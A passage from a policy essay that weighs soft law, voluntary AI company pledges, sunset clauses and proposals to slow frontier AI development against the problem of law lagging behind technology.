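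Later programs did worse. The Common Sense Initiative brought six industries together with regulators and environmental groups to improve the rules, but only four of its forty projects led to rule changes that the EPA acted on. Performance Track offered companies fewer routine inspections if they promised to do more than the law required. When the agency's inspector general sampled 30 members, only two had met all their commitments.

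Project XL let companies depart from the usual rules if they promised better results. Each agreement took an average of 26 months to negotiate and cost more than $350,000. The negotiations took longer than the 1.5 to 2 years Johnson found the EPA needed to finalize a proposed rule, though his figure excludes the time spent preparing the proposal. Project XL agreements were binding contracts, so they are a poor guide to how long a simple pledge takes. But they are a reason for caution about Soft Law 2.0, because soft law may lose much of its speed once negotiators add the means to enforce it.

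Waugh and Marchant concluded that voluntary programs tend to work better when backed by the threat of sanctions. They also quoted Neil Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, who found that purely voluntary programs are largely ineffective where polluters' interest in profit conflicts with the public interest.

### How AI companies kept their pledges

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, help people identify AI-generated images, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

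Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

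All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and no perfect scores.

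A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge worked, because the company might have done the same things without it, which is also a weakness of the 33/50 results.

The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, sixteen developers signed at the summit and promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. After the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen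 had not fully kept the promise. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, and eight of them had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The safety frameworks that companies have published are mostly vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a company that adopted the best practice of each competitor would score 54%. The scores measure only what companies promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own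 framework, and argues for independent reviewers.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group highly critical of these companies, but Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments that became weaker without a clear justification. Marchant counts ease of revision among soft law's advantages, but it also allows companies to weaken their commitments.

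Part of the problem is how governments design these pledges. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring what companies did. They recommend that future commitments be precise, publicly verifiable and suited to each company's role in the AI supply chain. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report listing what they did for each commitment. The report could also help show whether a company changed anything because of its pledge.

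### Whether the pacing problem excuses inaction

If everyone agrees that law can't keep up with technology, a government has a respectable excuse for not legislating. In an example from Marchant's 2019 paper, a committee of the British House of Lords heard testimony in 2018 that detailed legislation could be almost out of date by the time it was enacted. The committee concluded that general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage and recommended a voluntary code, which it said might later form the basis of a statute. The European Commission also chose guidelines over regulation that year but proposed the AI Act three years later, so starting with soft law can delay legislation without preventing it.

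Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, openly uses the pacing problem against new mandates. In The Bridge (2018), he wrote that many advocates of innovation will see it as more of a "pacing benefit", an intuition he thinks is generally sound. Some critics consider soft law too lax, and others fear that it gives officials too much informal power. Thierer replied that the pacing problem makes both objections "increasingly irrelevant". That doesn't follow, because faster technological change won't strengthen a code that is too weak to prevent some harm.

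Thierer (2022) cites Marchant in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* and also calls soft law a second-best option. He accepts that some technologies need immediate regulation or even prohibition, especially where the harm is highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. For most other cases he prefers soft law backed by lawsuits and enforcement after the fact. In Technology Liberation Front's *AI governance on the ground vs on the books* (2022), he points to American privacy policy, where soft law filled the gap after years of failed attempts to pass a federal law. Critics could use the same example against him, since soft law had not led to a federal law either.

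Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, contributed "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law" to the Arizona State project's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A carousel moves without getting anywhere, and the inventory gives the metaphor some support because it contains 158 statements of principles and very few programs that anyone could check.

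Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, and the historian Benjamin Hurlbut criticize the idea of a "law lag". The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* describes the usual account, in which "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards". Jasanoff argues in *Law, Science, and Technology* that law also shapes science and technology, for example by defining ownership and acceptable risk. The usual account could lead people to leave the big decisions to inventors and expect lawmakers only to deal with the consequences. Trade secret law, for instance, helps AI developers keep their model weights private. A government that leaves this protection in place has made a choice about AI, even if it has never passed an AI statute. This is a good reason not to treat the lag as inevitable, but it doesn't shorten the lag when a government needs a new law.

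The Charles Koch Foundation, established by an industrialist who has long opposed much government regulation, funded the Arizona State project, as Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose. Two writers from the Charles Koch Institute contributed an article that favored hard law for the government's use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial uses. The funding is a reason to read the project's case for soft law with some care. But its researchers reported that most programs had no visible means of enforcement, and its special issue included Calo's article.

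Marchant replies to skeptics that the alternative to soft law is often no oversight. In his 2021 essay, he recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to it. But the EPA had begun enforcing reviews of carbon nanotubes in 2008 without one, so there was some oversight even in his own example.

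The compliance data support his reply where promises require little of companies. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and legislators have since built on the practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. Marchant expected soft law to "harden" into regulation in this way.

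His reply is much weaker when keeping a promise would hurt a company's business. A company loses the most by pausing when a competitor is close behind, and four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Marchant himself wrote in 2021 that it would be hard to get AI companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. The comparison with no oversight has also become less convincing since 2019. The EU and California now impose binding duties on the largest developers, so a government that relies on pledges alone can't claim it had no alternative.

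## Sunset clauses, adaptive rules and proposals to slow AI

Marchant's remaining remedies, such as sunset clauses and periodic reviews, are meant to make hard law easier to change. In a chapter of the 2011 book, L.M. Gaudet and Marchant looked at how these remedies had performed and found the record "more complicated and problematic" than the theory.

### How expiry dates and reviews have worked

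Sunset clauses are attractive because they let legislators act before they know much and require them to reconsider the law once they know more. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, recommended a ban on human cloning that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed the ban, so the clause was never tested.

Gaudet and Marchant's main cautionary example is the Clean Water Act. By their account, Congress must reauthorize the Act every five years and rubber-stamps it each time because members don't want to reopen its biggest policy questions. They conclude that temporary legislation needs a "hammer", a provision that forces officials to deal with the substance. The conclusion is sensible, but the example is weaker than they suggest, because the Act's pollution limits don't expire. Only the authorization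 to spend money on its programs lapses, and Congress can keep funding them anyway. This is why every US environmental statute was still in force in 2008 despite being past its reauthorization date.

In 1984, Congress passed a staged ban on burying untreated hazardous waste. Each stage would take effect automatically unless the EPA had set treatment standards first, a mechanism known as a hammer provision. The EPA issued the last major set of standards in May 1990, just as the final ban was due. Even agencies thought to be ossified can evidently meet a deadline when missing it has serious consequences.

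The PATRIOT Act, which Gaudet and Marchant mention only in passing, is a better test of a sunset clause. Congress passed it weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks and put expiry dates on several surveillance powers, including the one that the National Security Agency later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. These powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress then renewed them in a law that ended bulk collection. They came up for renewal again in March 2020. Both chambers passed bills to extend them but never agreed on a final text, so the powers lapsed. The 2015 deadline led to the kind of review that supporters of sunset clauses hope for, but the 2020 deadline ended powers that majorities in both chambers had voted to keep.

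Periodic review avoids accidental repeal, but it has drawbacks. California's zero-emission vehicle rule of 1990 originally required 2% of large carmakers' sales to be zero-emission by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. Batteries improved more slowly than the regulators had hoped, and in 1996 they dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. The review corrected a mistake, although here the law had assumed faster progress than the technology made. But a carmaker that invested early to meet the 1998 target gained little over one that waited, and everyone learned that the state might relax the rule again. Gaudet and Marchant reply to this kind of complaint that confidence in a permanent law is worth little if the facts behind it are out of date, which is fair but doesn't help a company decide whether to build a factory.

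Gaudet and Marchant also checked the record of direct final rules, a shortcut for rules that nobody opposes. In a count published in 1999, agencies had issued 1,030 of them and withdrawn only 62 in whole or in part. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew 40% of its own, apparently because it was bad at predicting which rules would be controversial. Gaudet and Marchant conclude that the procedure suits minor changes. It therefore does little for the high-stakes rules that Pierce says ossification affects.

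### Expiry and review in AI laws

The clearest case of a review changing an AI rule is Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire a year later. It required members of licensed professions, such as doctors, to tell clients whenever they were dealing with generative AI. In March 2025 the legislature moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027, and limited this duty to high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or financial advice. The deadline probably helped bring about these changes, but Utah's legislature meets every year and might have amended the act anyway.

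The act also created an office that can give a company temporary relief from state rules while it tests an AI product under supervision. The office first studied mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law on them. This is close to what Marchant meant by adaptive governance, since officials studied a product before legislators wrote a rule for it.

California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism, an annual review. Each year the state's technology department must assess whether the law's main definitions still fit, including that of a "frontier model", which depends on whether training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The first assessment isn't due until January 1, 2027.

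The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission change parts of the law. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas the Act already names, such as employment and policing, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It can also change the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a change.

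By the end of 2025 the Commission had used neither power. It had to propose ordinary legislation to postpone the high-risk duties, the biggest change under discussion. The powers last five years from August 2024 but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a different kind of time limit, a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. Thierer had earlier argued for a moratorium as a "learning period". But ten years was nearly four times as long as ChatGPT had existed, and the bill didn't replace the state laws with federal AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had publicly opposed it, as he recalls in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

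### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that the best response to a widening gap between law and technology is often to wait. He draws on the idea of a "real option" in finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company deciding whether to build a plant can put off the decision until it knows more, and the ability to do so is worth money. In his view, regulators hold the same kind of option. Passing a rule uses up that option, so the rule should be valuable enough to justify the loss. He thinks the case for waiting is stronger because agencies and courts can apply existing law in the meantime.

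Rinehart admits that the regulator's option creates uncertainty for companies, and that some lobby for federal rules to end that uncertainty. Irreversible harm is a bigger problem for his argument. He says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a catastrophe helps only if someone can still stop it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used similar reasoning in 1974 to argue for caution about developing wild land, because nobody can restore it afterwards. Option value favors whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always doing nothing.

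Waiting also assumes that the legislature will be able to act later. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a rule would apply for two periods, with a benefit of 10 per period if a technology is dangerous and a loss of 8 per period if it is benign. The two cases are equally likely, and everyone learns which is true after the first period.

If the technology is equally likely to be dangerous or benign, a permanent rule gains 20 over the two periods in the first case and loses 16 in the second, for an average of 2. A legislature that waits gains nothing in the first period. In the second, it passes the rule only if the technology has proved dangerous, so it has a one-in-two chance of gaining 10, for an average of 5. A sunset rule gains 10 or loses 8 in the first period, for an average of 1. The legislature then renews it only if the technology has proved dangerous, which adds another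 5 on average, for a total of 6.

Now suppose gridlock blocks any later vote. The permanent rule is still worth 2, but a legislature that waited can never pass its rule, and the sunset rule expires after one period even if the technology is dangerous. The table also gives the values when the chance of danger is only 40%.

| Choice | Even odds, no gridlock | Even odds, gridlock | 40% chance of danger, no gridlock | 40% chance of danger, gridlock |
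|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 2 | 2 | -1.6 | -1.6 |
| Waiting | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sunset rule | 6 | 1 | 3.2 | -0.8 |

Without gridlock, the choice between waiting and a sunset rule depends only on the first period, before anyone knows whether the danger is real. A rule is worth having in that period only when the chance of danger is above four in nine (about 44%), so the sunset rule is better above that threshold and waiting is better at 40%.

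If gridlock blocks a vote, the legislature can't use what it has learned. This lowers the value of both waiting and the sunset rule by 5 when the chance of danger is 50%, and by 4 when it is 40%. At a 50% chance of danger, waiting becomes worse than the permanent rule once the chance of a blocked vote passes 60%, and the sunset rule does once that chance passes 80%.

This is a problem for Marchant, because gridlock is one of his own premises. He recommends sunset clauses, but if Congress is as incapable as he says, it may also fail to renew a law that is working. Rinehart has the same problem, since he starts from the observation that government is slow and then relies on it to act once the facts are known. Gridlock makes the first decision matter more, because the government may never make a second one, but it isn't always a reason to adopt a rule. Even with gridlock, doing nothing is the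 best choice when the chance of danger is 40%.

A drafter who expects gridlock can decide in advance what happens to a law if the legislature never votes on it again. The law should expire if an unnecessary rule would be a worse mistake than a missing one. Otherwise it should continue, with periodic review and an agency that can amend it, as in the EU. The example also assumes that people will learn whether the rule is needed regardless of what the legislature does. In practice, a reporting duty like SB 53's can help reveal this, which is a reason to pass such rules early.

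### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Marchant thought it highly unlikely that anyone would slow the technology instead. In 2026, however, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, called for this. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the pacing problem by comparing slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, argues that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up".

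Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better models. He says models can't yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines a law that would put a "speed limit" on this process. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report.

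Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the speed limit is one of five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. In a second post, Parekh says the government could also block a training run if a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards, and calls this close to a license to train. This would be a much bigger power than the speed limit, though the headlines were about the speed limit.

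Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. The company has also delayed the start of training its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

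If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, whereas the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would lengthen it by between a third and a half. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because engineers could keep using the previous model. The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's wait and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. A law could relieve some of that pressure by making every American competitor wait too.

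Critics also doubt that an AI company should be designing the measures to slow AI. Responding to the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November essay partly answers him, since it calls for a law and for the power to block training. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs had said in October that the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. The draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices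 left those ideas out.

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This can make Amodei's case for a slowdown look hypocritical, but it is also his best evidence that AI development is speeding up.

Enforcement would be difficult. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't easily see which model its engineers used to design the next one. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic floated a global slowdown earlier, it said leading developers would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The speed limit therefore depends on the evaluators inside the companies. It also depends on a definition of "significantly more capable", which a company could try to avoid meeting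 by making many small improvements. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts only six to twelve months behind in most cases. He wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead while American companies slow down.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it faces long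 odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but a bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is a more sympathetic critic in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and has wanted an AI agency since 2023, but he objects to a permanent ban that only one country would adopt.

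The permanent ban also risks repeating the problem with the Delaney Clause, whose absolute wording stayed in force for decades after scientific understanding had changed. AI models already outperform most people at many cognitive tasks and fall short at others, so regulators and courts would have to decide what "exceeds human cognitive ability" means. If they read the phrase too broadly, only Congress could correct the text.

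The temporary pause is better designed, because it works like the hammer in the hazardous waste law. If the new department did nothing, the pause would continue, so the companies would have a strong reason to help it finish its rules. But the length of the pause would depend on the speed of American rulemaking, and this department would first have to hire staff.
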